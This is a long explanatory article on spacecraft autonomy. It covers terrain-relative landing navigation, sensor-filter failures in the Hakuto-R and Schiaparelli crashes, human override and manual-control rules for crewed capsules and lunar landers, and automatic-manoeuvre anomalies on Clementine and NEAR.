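These landmarks are less reliable than asteroids because their positions in the public catalogue can be wrong by kilometres. FALCON can also use its sightings to correct the catalogue. In three days, it improved the orbit estimates for more than 200 objects without help from operators. NASA says the predictions were better than those from ground stations, but it does not say by how much, or how accurately Starling found its own position.

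The catalogue still came from the ground, and NASA doesn't describe any burn based on FALCON's results. But a satellite needs better estimates of debris orbits before it can decide to dodge without waiting for new data from Earth. *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment* reports that NASA has extended the mission until at least 2028. Later in 2026, the agency plans to have the four satellites share their sightings and refine their positions together.

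## How does a lander avoid hazards in its last minutes?

A lander avoids hazards by predicting where it will touch down, checking that spot against a map or a scan of the ground, and steering to a safer one if its fuel allows. On Mars, its computer must do this alone. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its signal took 11 minutes to reach Earth, according to Fierce Electronics' *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system*. The descent took seven minutes, so it ended about four minutes before controllers could learn that it had begun.

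The Moon is much closer, and a signal from there reaches Earth in about 1.3 seconds. But a lander falling at 50 metres per second drops about 130 metres before a reply to its signal can arrive. In 1969 Neil Armstrong could fly the Apollo 11 lander past a boulder field because he saw the boulders through his window, as JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* (2019) describes. A robotic lander needs sensors and software to do the same job.

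### From a measurement to a divert

The computer starts with an estimate of the lander's position and speed. An *inertial measurement unit* measures rotation and acceleration, and the software adds these up over time to track the lander's orientation, speed and position. Errors in the measurements add up too. An altimeter measures the distance to the ground by bouncing radar or laser pulses off the surface, but it doesn't show which part of the surface is below.

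*Terrain-relative navigation* finds the lander's position by matching the ground below to a stored map. It is closely related to the optical navigation that probes use on their way to comets and asteroids. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), the two Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004, were the first real mission to sense the terrain and use the result for guidance.

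A map made from orbit may not show every dangerous rock, so some landers use *hazard detection*, which measures the shape of the ground during the descent, often with a laser scanner. *Optimizing Terrain Mapping and Landing Site Detection for Autonomous UAVs* (2022) describes an alternative that needs only a moving camera. The software builds a height map from the pictures and fits flat planes to it to separate safe ground from unsafe. It then searches near the site people chose beforehand for the spot farthest from unsafe ground.

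The lander also has to be able to reach the new site. To shift sideways by a distance *d* and come to rest again in a time *t*, it can accelerate for half the time and brake for the other half, which requires a sideways acceleration of

$$a = \frac{4d}{t^2}$$

A lander sees the ground in more detail as it descends, but the longer it waits, the fewer landing sites it can reach. Moving 600 metres sideways takes an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared with 40 seconds left, and four times that with 20 seconds left.

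### Perseverance and its map of hazards

Perseverance was heading for Jezero Crater, which has cliffs, boulder fields and dunes that would trap a rover. Before launch, people identified these hazards from orbital pictures or inferred them (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*). The spacecraft carried a map of the hazards and a second map showing what the ground looked like from above. The maps covered an area 20 kilometres square, in case wind blew the lander off course.

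About four kilometres above the surface, while the rover was still under its parachute, a camera began taking one picture a second. The software used its estimates of height and tilt to stretch each picture to match the map's scale and orientation. JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* describes how the software then slid small squares of the picture across the map to find where the patterns of light and dark matched best. It began with squares about 1.5 kilometres wide, matching five in each of three pictures. It then used squares about 125 metres wide, matching up to 150 per picture.

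The software also narrowed its search as it corrected its position. Each coarse search covered 1,024 map pixels of 12 metres, or about 12 kilometres, which left plenty of room for the starting error of 3.2 kilometres given in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021). After the coarse matches had corrected the position, the fine searches covered only 600 metres.

Some matches were wrong, and the software threw them out. Suppose four landmarks put the lander 900 metres east of its expected position and a fifth puts it two kilometres north. The fifth is probably a patch of ground that looks similar to the real landmark. Because the other four agree with each other, the expected position should change to match them. This safeguard has limits, because every match depends on the same camera and map. Johnson lists conditions for the system to work, including a tilt of less than 45 degrees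 and the Sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon.

Once the software knew the lander's position, it calculated where the lander would come down and looked that point up on the hazard map. It could move the landing point by up to 600 metres. The software chose a safe target within reach and passed it to the guidance system that NASA had already used for the Curiosity rover (Dutta, *Mars 2020 Perseverance Edl Gnc Safe Target Selection Reconstruction*).

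Johnson, who led the system's development, told Fierce Electronics that the team had expected Perseverance to land in the flat middle of the target area, but the wind carried the parachute southeast. The computer picked the safest site it could reach with the remaining fuel, far from the intended one. Perseverance touched down five metres from the chosen point. The mission had required it to land within 60 metres, and *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best estimate shortly before the landing was 33 metres.

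Those five metres measure how precisely the lander reached its target point. The safety of that point depended on the map that people had drawn, because the computer used the camera only to find its position, not to look for rocks. The rover came down among small boulders, but there were large, sharp ones nearby.

Perseverance could also have landed without terrain-relative navigation, because that system only gave the older guidance a target. In 2019, JPL estimated that the chance of landing safely at a good location was about 85% without it and 99% with it. One successful landing can't confirm either estimate, but the difference explains why NASA had earlier considered Jezero too dangerous.

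### OSIRIS-REx and the option to back away

In October 2020, NASA's OSIRIS-REx had to touch Bennu, an asteroid only about 500 metres across, for a few seconds and collect loose material. *Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis* (Moreau, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers had designed the spacecraft to come down within 25 metres of its target because they expected a fairly uniform surface of fine grains. Instead, they found boulders as big as cars and even buildings. The best site, Nightingale, was about eight metres wide, with boulders several metres in size around it.

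The planned guidance, which measured distances with a laser, could aim to within about 25 metres at best. The team switched to a backup, Natural Feature Tracking, which was expected to be accurate to a few metres. It compared pictures from the descent with a catalogue of Bennu's features, which the team had to build from detailed maps. After the spacecraft arrived at Bennu, the engineers also wrote software to hold a hazard map, a grid of locations where contact would be dangerous.

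People on Earth guided OSIRIS-REx around Bennu until its descent, but they needed about 24 hours after receiving pictures to send new instructions, and the descent lasted less than four and a half hours. The mission's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020) gives the timetable. About 23 minutes before contact, the computer predicted the spacecraft's position and speed at the next burn and adjusted the two remaining burns accordingly. A 66-second burn sent the spacecraft down towards the surface, and a ten-second burn slowed the descent and matched the spacecraft's motion to the asteroid's rotation.

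The spacecraft made its last decision five metres above the ground, with about a minute left. Its computer compared the predicted contact point with the hazard map. If the point was safe, the spacecraft would continue. Otherwise it would make a *wave-off*, firing its thrusters to back away without touching the surface. The team had used the same map before the descent to estimate the chance of a safe contact, according to *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022).

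OSIRIS-REx continued, touched Bennu less than a metre from its target and collected its sample at the first attempt. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* describes this as the first time an autonomous optical system had used natural terrain features to guide a spacecraft to a planetary surface. The predicted point was safe, so the flight did not test the decision to wave off, but it did test the retreat because the spacecraft had to make a similar burn after taking the sample.

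OSIRIS-REx could back away because Bennu's gravity is so weak that the spacecraft had orbited it at a few centimetres per second. An unnecessary wave-off would have meant another attempt, while touching a boulder could have ended the mission, so it made sense to retreat if in doubt. Perseverance was going to reach the ground within a minute or so regardless, and its computer could only select where it landed.

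### How a filter can reject the truth

A lander's software needs a rule for deciding whether to accept a measurement that disagrees with its estimate. Suppose the computer estimates the lander's height above the ground as 5,000 metres, with a standard deviation of 30 metres, and the altimeter's error has a standard deviation of 40 metres. The combined error has a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²), or 50 metres. A common rule accepts a reading within three standard deviations of the estimate, which here means within 150 metres.

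A reading of 5,060 metres passes. The software then corrects its estimate as a Kalman filter does, moving it part of the way towards the reading:

$$\hat h_{\text{new}} = 5{,}000 + \frac{30^2}{30^2+40^2}\times 60 \approx 5{,}022\ \text{m}$$

The standard deviation of the estimate shrinks from 30 metres to 24. If an electrical glitch now produces a reading of 200 metres, the software rightly discards it, because accepting it could make the lander drop its parachute or stop its engine kilometres above the surface.

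Now suppose the lander, still at an estimated 5,000 metres, crosses the edge of a crater whose floor lies 3,000 metres lower. The altimeter correctly reads about 8,010 metres. That is 60 standard deviations from the estimate, so the software discards it, as it did the glitch, and then discards the next reading too. With no accepted readings, the lander keeps subtracting its descent from the old estimate and reaches a calculated height of zero while it is still three kilometres above the crater floor.

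The 30-metre figure was at fault because it accounted for the error that engineers expected over ground of known height, but not for a drop in the terrain.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1: a correct reading thrown away

The Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon in April 2023. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the flight went well at first, and the altitude calculated from the inertial unit came to agree with the laser rangefinder's readings. Then the lander passed over the rim of Atlas crater, a cliff about three kilometres high, and the measured altitude jumped.

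ispace (2023) found that the gap between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the software allowed for. The software classed the reading as a sensor fault and shut out the rangefinder's data from then on. Engineers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the hardware failed, but the rangefinder was working.

The lander carried out the rest of the landing sequence almost perfectly, but about five kilometres above the surface. There it was upright and had slowed to less than one metre per second, with an estimated altitude of zero. It kept descending at that speed, but reaching the surface would have taken at least 83 minutes, and the fuel ran out long before that. A fall from that height on the Moon lasts about 80 seconds and ends at nearly 130 metres per second.

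The cliff accounts for only about three of the five kilometres. Drift in the inertial estimate could explain the rest, because nothing corrected it after the software stopped using the rangefinder, though ispace does not say so in its announcement.

The company says the mistake arose because it moved the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021 and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The cliff was already known, so the software could have predicted the jump if it had included a terrain map.

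### Schiaparelli: a correct reading misread

Schiaparelli, an ESA test lander, crashed on Mars in October 2016 even though its software used the altimeter's readings. *ExoMars 2016*, the official inquiry report, describes the sequence of events (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The computer triggers the parachute, and the lander begins to swing violently |
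| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield drops away on schedule |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on and measures correct distances |
| 14:46:46 | The software brings the radar data into its calculations despite a failed check |
| 14:46:49 | The parachute and back shell separate |
| 14:46:51 | The braking thrusters fire |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters shut down about 3.7 kilometres above the ground |
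| 14:47:28 | Schiaparelli hits the surface at about 150 metres per second |

When the parachute inflated, the lander briefly rotated faster than its inertial unit could measure, so the unit *saturated* and raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate, but it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, nearly upside down.

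The error grew large enough to be fatal because the saturation flag stayed on longer than expected. The saturation lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). This implies an assumed rotation of roughly 165 degrees per second. Engineers had believed that the flag would last only 15 milliseconds. At the same rate, that would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

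The swinging soon died down, but the false orientation remained in the computer. A radar altimeter measures distance along its beam, and the software converts this distance *r* into a height by allowing for the estimated angle θ between the lander's axis and the vertical:

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

With θ at 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a correct radar distance of four kilometres became a height of −3.9 kilometres, below the ground.

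The software did detect a conflict when it compared the radar's results with those of the inertial unit, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had expected that such a failure would mean a radar fault. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without its radar, so the software was to use the radar data anyway. It had no rule for checking whether its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong.

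A negative height met every condition for ending the flight. It was below the limit for releasing the parachute. The software then shut down the thrusters because the lander's calculated energy, which combined height and speed, was below the shutdown limit as soon as the thrusters started. At −3.7 kilometres, the height contributed about −13,700 joules per kilogram, while even a speed of 100 metres per second would have added only 5,000. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, the lander also activated the systems meant for use on the ground.

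### A bad sensor or a bad estimate?

The altimeter was right in both crashes. A rule to trust it over the software's estimate might have saved Hakuto-R, but not Schiaparelli, whose software used the radar readings but misinterpreted them. Such a rule would also let a single altimeter glitch trigger an early shutdown. The software cannot determine which of two sources is wrong from the size of their disagreement, so it needs other information.

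Schiaparelli's radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which contradicted the lander's estimate that it was nearly upside down, because echoes would have been impossible in that position. The inquiry recommended that future software check for such contradictions and reject, for example, any negative altitude or any fall from 3.7 kilometres to below ground level within one second.

Repeated readings can help too. In the earlier example, a lander descending at 50 metres per second over the crater floor would get readings of 8,010, 7,960 and 7,910 metres, one second apart. A stuck sensor would repeat one number, and random glitches would give scattered readings. After several readings that match the descent, the software could allow for a large error in its own estimate by raising the estimate's standard deviation from 30 metres to, say, 1,500. The next reading would then pass the test and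 correct nearly the whole error. But readings from an altimeter with a constant offset would also match the descent, so the software could still accept a wrong altitude.

A lander that detects a contradiction in its data must still try to land, because it can't stop in mid-air and wait for instructions. Tolker-Nielsen's inquiry board wanted backup modes that would attempt a landing with whatever data remained trustworthy. It believed Schiaparelli could have used its radar to work out which way was down and might still have landed safely.

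It makes sense for a lander's software to require stronger evidence before an irreversible step than before a small correction. The lander can reverse a slight change of course a second later, but it cannot reattach a parachute. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because the lander burns fuel the whole time. Hakuto-R crashed because it ran out of fuel while still trying to detect the ground.

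## Who has the last word on a crewed spacecraft?

The ground, the crew and the computer each have the last word on a crewed spacecraft at different points in the flight. Flight controllers decide whether the International Space Station should dodge a piece of debris, but a computer can pull a crew away from a failing rocket before anyone understands what went wrong. During docking, the computer normally steers while people watch and can stop it.

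### Debris and the space station

Controllers in Houston and Moscow decide together whether to move the station, which has nothing like Starlink's onboard planner. Analysts first look for any object due to enter a flat box around the station, about 50 kilometres square and a few kilometres deep. If the chance of a collision is above 1 in 100,000, the controllers plan a burn unless it would upset the mission's objectives. If the chance is above 1 in 10,000, they move the station unless the burn would put the crew at greater risk.

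Both exceptions require judgement. A burn might disturb an experiment, or leave the station in the wrong orbit for a capsule due to arrive that week. Controllers have time to weigh these effects because the station has dodged debris only about forty times since 1999, while a single Starlink satellite now makes about that many burns in a year.

Planning a burn from scratch used to take more than a day, so the station's partners prepared a standard burn that they could order within a few hours. They used it in October 2014, when a fragment of Cosmos 2251, the Russian satellite destroyed in the 2009 collision, was due to pass within about four kilometres. With about six hours' notice, controllers fired the thrusters of a docked European cargo ship for four minutes. The burn changed the station's speed by half a metre per second and raised its orbit by about a kilometre.

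Sometimes a debris warning comes too late even for a prepared burn. In July 2015 the three people on the International Space Station had about an hour and a half's notice of a fragment from an old weather satellite. They climbed into their Soyuz capsule and closed the hatch, ready to leave if the debris hit. Controllers can accept a slow decision partly because the crew can shelter in the capsule.

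### When a rocket fails

On 11 October 2018, one of the four side boosters of a Soyuz rocket struck the core stage as it separated, about two minutes after launch. The escape system detected the failure and pulled the capsule, Soyuz MS-10, away from the rocket. Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague, the two men on board, did not have to decide anything. They endured almost seven times normal gravity and landed safely in Kazakhstan about 20 minutes after lift-off.

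Waiting even two seconds for the crew to trigger an escape can leave the capsule much closer to an exploding rocket. Suppose a rocket will explode in three seconds, and its escape motors can accelerate the capsule away at ten times Earth's gravity. If the computer fires them at once, the capsule will be about 440 metres clear when the rocket explodes. If an astronaut takes two seconds to see the warning and turn a handle, it will be about 50 metres clear.

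NASA's technical standard for crewed spacecraft (2023) requires the spacecraft to monitor its rocket and abort automatically when it detects that a catastrophic failure is coming. If safety officers on the ground order the rocket destroyed, their command must also trigger the abort, and the explosion must be delayed long enough for the capsule to get away.

The crew and the ground must each also be able to start an abort, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. Controllers needed that ability in 1983, when fire broke out under a Soyuz rocket on the launch pad and burned through cables that the escape system depended on. They had to send the abort command by radio, and the capsule left the pad seconds before the rocket exploded.

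An automatic system can also react to a failure that has not happened. In July 1985, nearly six minutes after the Space Shuttle Challenger launched, one of its three main engines shut down automatically because faulty sensors showed it overheating. Sensors on a second engine then began to fail in the same way. Jenny Howard, a flight controller in Houston, told the crew to disable the automatic shutdown, and the two remaining engines carried the shuttle to a lower orbit than planned.

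Howard had time and a second source of information, which the MS-10 crew lacked. The first shutdown had already shown how the sensors could fail, and she could compare their readings with other engine data. Disabling a shutdown limit is still risky. If the second engine really had been overheating, her instruction could have destroyed the shuttle.

### How docking leaves time to object

A capsule docks slowly enough for people to follow what the computer is doing. Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station, has planned stopping points about 400, 220 and 20 metres from the station. Controllers must agree before it leaves each one, which is approval by consent. Between stops it keeps going unless someone intervenes, which is approval by exception.

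While it moves, the capsule has to stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the docking port. In a hypothetical example, the corridor's sides open out at ten degrees from the centre line. A capsule 200 metres out is closing at ten centimetres per second, and a small error makes it drift sideways at two centimetres per second. The corridor extends 35 metres to each side at that range, so the drift does no harm at first. After about 16 minutes, the capsule is 106 metres from the port and 19 metres off the centre line. It crosses the edge of the corridor there, and the computer breaks off the approach.

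An astronaut watching the same approach would see the capsule six metres off the line after only five minutes. If the astronaut took ten seconds to think about it, the capsule would cover one metre of the remaining distance. Designers also choose paths so that a capsule that loses its thrusters early in the approach will drift clear of the station.

Crew on the station also need some control over an arriving cargo ship, because it might hit them. NASA requires them to be able to follow its path and send it at least three commands: hold, continue and break out. None of these commands lets them steer the ship. A crew inside the moving spacecraft must have much more control.

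### NASA's rules on manual control

These rules belong to *human-rating*, the process by which NASA certifies that a spacecraft can carry people safely. In December 2023, NASA moved the technical requirements, unchanged, from a chapter of a broader procedural document, NPR 8705.2, into a separate standard. NASA's list of directives shows the procedural document as edition 8705.2C, with an expiry date of July 2025. NASA also has a document for crewed flights beyond Earth orbit, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024).

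In the standard, *automated* means that a system works without human control, but *autonomous* means only that the spacecraft does not depend on the Earth. The second term can mislead, because by this definition an astronaut flying home by hand without a working radio is operating autonomously.

| What the crew must be able to do | Where NASA allows an exception |
|---|---|
| Control the spacecraft's path and orientation by hand | In the atmosphere during launch, if limits on stress and heating remove the benefit; under parachutes; on a station with no engines available |
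| Override high-level automation, including an automatic abort | If the change to manual control would cause a catastrophe |
| Start an abort during launch | None stated |

The launch exception covers roughly the first 30 kilometres of the climb. During this stretch, a rocket has to keep its angle to the airflow within tight limits or it will break up, and the crew can generally learn those limits only from the guidance computer. NASA sees no benefit in letting the crew steer by hand if they can only follow the computer's directions.

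The exception to the override rule is looser because it lets each programme and NASA's technical authorities decide when switching to manual control would be too dangerous. They could reasonably disagree about the last seconds before a landing.

NASA is stricter about what counts as manual control. *Guidance* software decides where the spacecraft should go, and *flight control* software turns that decision into thruster firings. The crew must at least be able to bypass the guidance software and choose any path the spacecraft can physically fly. A screen that offers only "continue", "retreat" and "land at site B" would not qualify, because the guidance software would still limit the choices.

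This minimum still leaves the crew dependent on the flight control software. NASA considers a fully independent control system the most robust solution but does not require one.

The spacecraft must also be easy to fly. Test pilots rate this on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). NASA requires a rating of 1 to 3 when the spacecraft's controls are working properly, but may accept a worse rating after a failure or in a very difficult phase of flight. This exception is hard to avoid, but it means the crew may have to take over when the spacecraft is hardest to fly.

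NASA requires all this partly because it does not expect software to be perfect. NASA acknowledges in the standard that proving a complex program will never behave dangerously is very difficult, and it requires a way to limit the harm if the program does. Because people also make mistakes, the spacecraft must survive at least one accidental action by an astronaut or controller, even when another part of the system has already failed.

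### What happened when people took over

Gemini 8 is the classic case for giving a crew manual control. In March 1966 Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked with an uncrewed target, the Agena, and the joined spacecraft soon began to roll. They suspected the Agena and undocked, but the cause was a stuck-on thruster on their own spacecraft. Without the Agena's mass, the capsule spun faster, reaching about one turn per second and bringing the men close to blacking out. Armstrong switched off the main set of thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry.

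The crew's first decision was reasonable but wrong, and it made the spin worse. They recovered because they could shut off one set of thrusters and still had another. The case supports independent controls at least as much as it supports human judgement, and it is weak evidence about overriding software because an electrical fault caused the spin.

Soyuz TM-5's return to Earth in September 1988 is a closer test of human override. The engine did not fire on time because a sensor could not confirm which way the capsule was pointing. Seven minutes later the sensor confirmed the capsule's orientation, and the computer started the burn. Aleksandr Lyakhov, the commander, shut the engine down within seconds. The capsule had travelled about 3,000 kilometres during the delay, so a full burn would have landed it that far from the planned area. He and his crewmate landed safely the next day.

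In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule was approaching the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew when five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working. Butch Wilmore, the commander, took manual control and held the capsule steady, though he could no longer fully control its movement. Controllers then asked him to let go of the controls while they tried to restart the thrusters. Four worked again, and the computer completed the docking.

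Wilmore and the controllers on the ground needed each other. He could keep the capsule in place for a while but could not repair its thrusters. By taking over, he gave the controllers the time they needed to diagnose the problem, after which people handed the steering back to the computer.

The strongest evidence on the other side is the collision of a Progress cargo ship with Russia's Mir station on 25 June 1997. Progress ships normally docked automatically. Russian managers wanted to know whether a cosmonaut could dock one by remote control, partly to save the cost of the automatic equipment. Vasily Tsibliyev steered from inside Mir with two hand controllers, watching video from a camera on the approaching ship.

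Tsibliyev could hardly make out Mir against the clouds in the picture. The radar that would have given him distance and speed was off, because engineers thought it had interfered with the picture in an earlier test. His crewmates looked for the ship through the windows and spotted it late. He braked, but the ship hit the Spektr module at about three metres per second and punctured it. The crew cut the cables running through the hatch and sealed the module off.

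The accident is not a fair test of a person against a computer, because managers had taken away the measurements that either would have needed. The missing measurements also make it relevant, since a crew that takes over in an emergency may well do so because sensors have failed, and will then have to fly with the same poor information. People on Mir also helped to save it afterwards. The collision had set the station turning, and the American astronaut Michael Foale estimated the rate by holding his thumb against the stars, which helped controllers stop the rotation.

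### Nauka: nobody could turn it off

On 29 July 2021 the Russian module Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later Nauka's thrusters began to fire, apparently because a software fault made it try to back away from the station. The station rotated about one and a half times before it stopped.

The crew had no way to turn off Nauka's thrusters. Controllers could send it commands only through ground stations in Russia, and the next pass was about an hour away. The controllers used the thrusters of another Russian module, and then of a docked Progress spacecraft, to counter Nauka's thrust until it stopped firing, probably because it ran out of usable propellant.

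Many people had authority over the station that afternoon, but none had a working connection to the module causing the trouble. A "break out" command would not have helped, because the module was already docked and its thrusters were, in effect, already trying to push it away. NASA requires that people be able to control a crewed spacecraft remotely where this would prevent a catastrophe, but it explicitly does not require continuous radio coverage. For a module whose thrusters can turn the whole station, an onboard cut-off switch would protect against a loss of contact more cheaply than extra ground stations.

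### Why taking over is hard

A crew's piloting skills fade while automation does the flying. Tsibliyev had last trained for the docking on the ground more than four months before the Mir collision. An astronaut on a modern capsule may complete a mission without steering it, so nearly all practice has to be in simulators. Practising in flight uses propellant and carries risks, and the Mir collision happened during a trial of this kind.

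A late takeover also requires the spacecraft to manoeuvre much harder. Suppose a lander is hovering down towards the Moon, 30 seconds from touchdown, and its pilot wants to move 50 metres sideways to avoid a crater. If the pilot starts immediately, the sideways acceleration needed is 4 × 50 / 30², or 0.22 metres per second squared. In the Moon's gravity, the lander has to tilt about 8 degrees to produce it. If the pilot spends the first 15 seconds working out what is happening, the acceleration needed is four times as large and the tilt is about 29 degrees. The crew may still have the right to override the computer at that point, but it is much less useful.

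Misunderstanding what the computer is doing can be just as dangerous. About three hours after Lyakhov stopped the late burn on Soyuz TM-5, he and the controllers tried again, and the engine cut out after six seconds. They hadn't realised that the computer was using a program left over from an earlier docking mission. The crew had the authority to command a burn but were wrong about which program would carry it out.

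Displays can help with part of this. NASA requires them to mark any value that is stale, missing or unknown, so that a crew does not fly by a number that stopped updating a minute ago. A crew must also be able to monitor the spacecraft, which NASA explains as knowing where it is, what condition it is in and what it is doing, but not why it is doing it. If a lander suddenly tilts to the left, the computer may have detected a boulder, or a sensor may have given it bad data, as Schiaparelli's did. The movement is the same either way, so a pilot who cannot see the reason has to guess whether to intervene.

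### Orion, Crew Dragon and Starliner

The three American capsules now in use or under test all fly mainly by computer but give the crew some control. Orion, NASA's capsule for Moon missions, has hand controllers. For Artemis II, its first crewed flight, NASA planned a roughly 70-minute test in which the astronauts would steer Orion by hand around their rocket's spent upper stage. The stage would stand in for a docking target, and the crew would judge how precisely the capsule responded. Later crews will need to know this because NASA intends Orion to dock with test versions of both lunar landers in Earth orbit on Artemis III, now planned for 2027.

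SpaceX at first wanted Crew Dragon to have only touchscreens, with few commands for astronauts to fly the capsule, while NASA wanted something like the joysticks of earlier spacecraft. According to The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026), a blog that quotes press reports, Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working for SpaceX, helped broker a compromise that kept the touchscreens but let astronauts use them to fly the capsule. Doug Hurley did so briefly on the first crewed flight in 2020, before the computer docked the capsule.

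Whether a spacecraft has touchscreens or joysticks probably matters less than how many commands the pilot can give with them. A touchscreen that allows any possible path can meet NASA's minimum, which a joystick fails if it only selects from a computer's list. However, a pilot cannot find a touchscreen control by feel while the cabin is shaking.

Even with the compromise, Crew Dragon did not meet the whole requirement. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports, from an audit by the agency's inspector general, that NASA gave SpaceX a waiver on manual control. SpaceX had by then flown the cargo version of Dragon for years, which gave NASA some evidence that the automation worked. The evidence was incomplete because the early cargo ships did not dock themselves, but stopped about ten metres from the station, where astronauts caught them with its robotic arm.

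Boeing gave Starliner more traditional hand controls, and they proved useful on its 2024 flight, but NASA later classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That decision took 21 months, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The capsule returned without its crew, its next flight will carry only cargo, and NASA is unlikely to certify it for regular crewed flights before 2027.

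The inspector general also found that NASA had not used its contractual right to see Boeing's data from simulator training, and so had not fully analysed the failures that occurred there. Those data matter for manual control as well as for the spacecraft, because astronauts who practise a takeover in a simulator that behaves differently from the capsule can learn the wrong reactions.

### The dispute over the lunar landers

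NASA has hired SpaceX to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of its Starship, and Blue Origin to do so with its Blue Moon lander. NASA requires both landers to let the crew take manual control in every phase of flight. The NASA Office of Inspector General reported in March 2026 that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets this requirement. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions on manual control.

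In arguing for manual control, NASA's inspector general points out that Apollo crews used it in all six landings, as The Space Review's *The Mars Tax* reports. The auditors fear that a fault in Starship's automation could kill the crew if the astronauts cannot intervene. Because of the signal delay, help from the ground would come too late.

The Apollo lander could in principle land itself, but none of the six commanders who landed on the Moon let it, so nobody knows how many automatic landings would have failed. The commanders still relied on the computer. In the usual mode, they tilted the lander with a hand controller and adjusted its rate of descent with a switch, while the computer worked the thrusters and the engine's throttle. Apollo 11 is the best single piece of evidence for giving a person the last word, because its computer was steering toward a boulder field it could not detect.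 A modern lander with a laser scanner might have avoided the boulders by itself.

There is a reasonable case for more automation. A computer can react faster than a pilot and does not get out of practice. Each manual mode also adds software that engineers have to test and a switch that someone can use at the wrong moment. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that delays to Starship could leave astronauts without the time or facilities to train properly on the lander's controls. For an undertrained crew, taking over could be more dangerous than leaving the computer in control.

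Starship's size makes a clumsy takeover by the pilot especially risky. The lander will be 52 metres tall, compared with about 7 metres for Apollo's, and the auditors already worry that it could tip over on rough ground near the Moon's south pole. The pilot would have to land it upright and almost motionless from a cabin some 35 metres above the lander's base.

The lander's lack of a track record weakens SpaceX's position. The auditors accept that Crew Dragon could draw on its cargo flights, but Starship will not have comparable experience of landing on the Moon before it carries a crew. They also report that NASA's own tracking shows the manual-control risk getting worse. If the two sides don't agree before the critical design review, when engineers finalize most of the details, automation could become the only way to land. Changing the design later would take time, and the auditors think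 SpaceX might then ask for another waiver.

NASA has agreed to study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, as its inspector general recommended. One lesson might be that a waiver should depend on flight experience in the same phase of flight. By that standard, dockings in Earth orbit would do little to justify an automatic landing on the Moon.

Both companies must land without a crew before astronauts go, and NASA says it will certify the landers before any crewed mission. A successful uncrewed landing would be good evidence that the automation works, though a single landing is a small sample. It would not test whether an astronaut would notice a fault in time, take over and land safely. Unless NASA adds another test, astronauts will not do all of this on the Moon until a real fault requires it.

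## How have automatic manoeuvres gone wrong?

In the best-documented accidents with automatic manoeuvres, a small problem such as a jolt or a slightly wrong speed, rather than a broken engine, set off an automatic response that contained its own error. Clementine in 1994, NEAR in 1998, DART in 2005 and Hitomi in 2016 lost fuel, time or the whole mission in this or a similar way.

### Clementine: eleven minutes of thrust

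Clementine, a small American probe, mapped the Moon for two months in 1994 and then left for the asteroid Geographos, where it was going to test autonomous navigation. NASA reports that on 7 May a computer problem made a thruster fire until the propellant ran out. The firing left the probe spinning about 80 times a minute, and controllers cancelled the visit to Geographos.

Clementine's safeguard was a timer that should have limited each thruster firing to a tenth of a second, but the thrusters stayed open for 11 minutes. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reports that the timer was software and contained a bug nobody had found. The National Academies' *Mission Implementation* describes a hurried 22-month development, a launch before all the software was ready, frequent computer crashes and an exhausted team, and suggests that the exhaustion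 may have contributed to the loss.

NEAR's designers learned from Clementine and put their timers in electronic hardware. These timers shut off a thruster after 20 or 40 milliseconds unless the computer repeated the command to fire. NEAR still wasted a large part of its fuel because its computer repeated the command thousands of times.

### NEAR: a normal jolt and a missing command

On 20 December 1998 NEAR was 238,000 kilometres from the asteroid Eros. Its main engine was due to fire for 15 minutes and add 650 metres per second, so that the probe could catch up with Eros. The engine stopped a fraction of a second after it started.

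The onboard software would abort the burn if the accelerometers measured a sideways acceleration above 0.10 metres per second squared, which could mean that the engine was pushing the probe off course. It averaged four readings taken over 0.04 seconds. At ignition, the module that held the engine flexed against the rest of the probe, and the reading probably went above 0.15. Even if the whole probe had accelerated sideways at that rate for 0.04 seconds, its speed would have changed by only six millimetres per second.

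The jolt was normal for this engine. The engine had fired only once before in flight, in July 1997. The accelerometers recorded a similar jolt then, but the team did not recognise its importance. Hoffman and colleagues, the board that investigated the accident, think the software should have ignored the accelerometers during ignition, or at least filtered their readings more heavily or used a higher limit.

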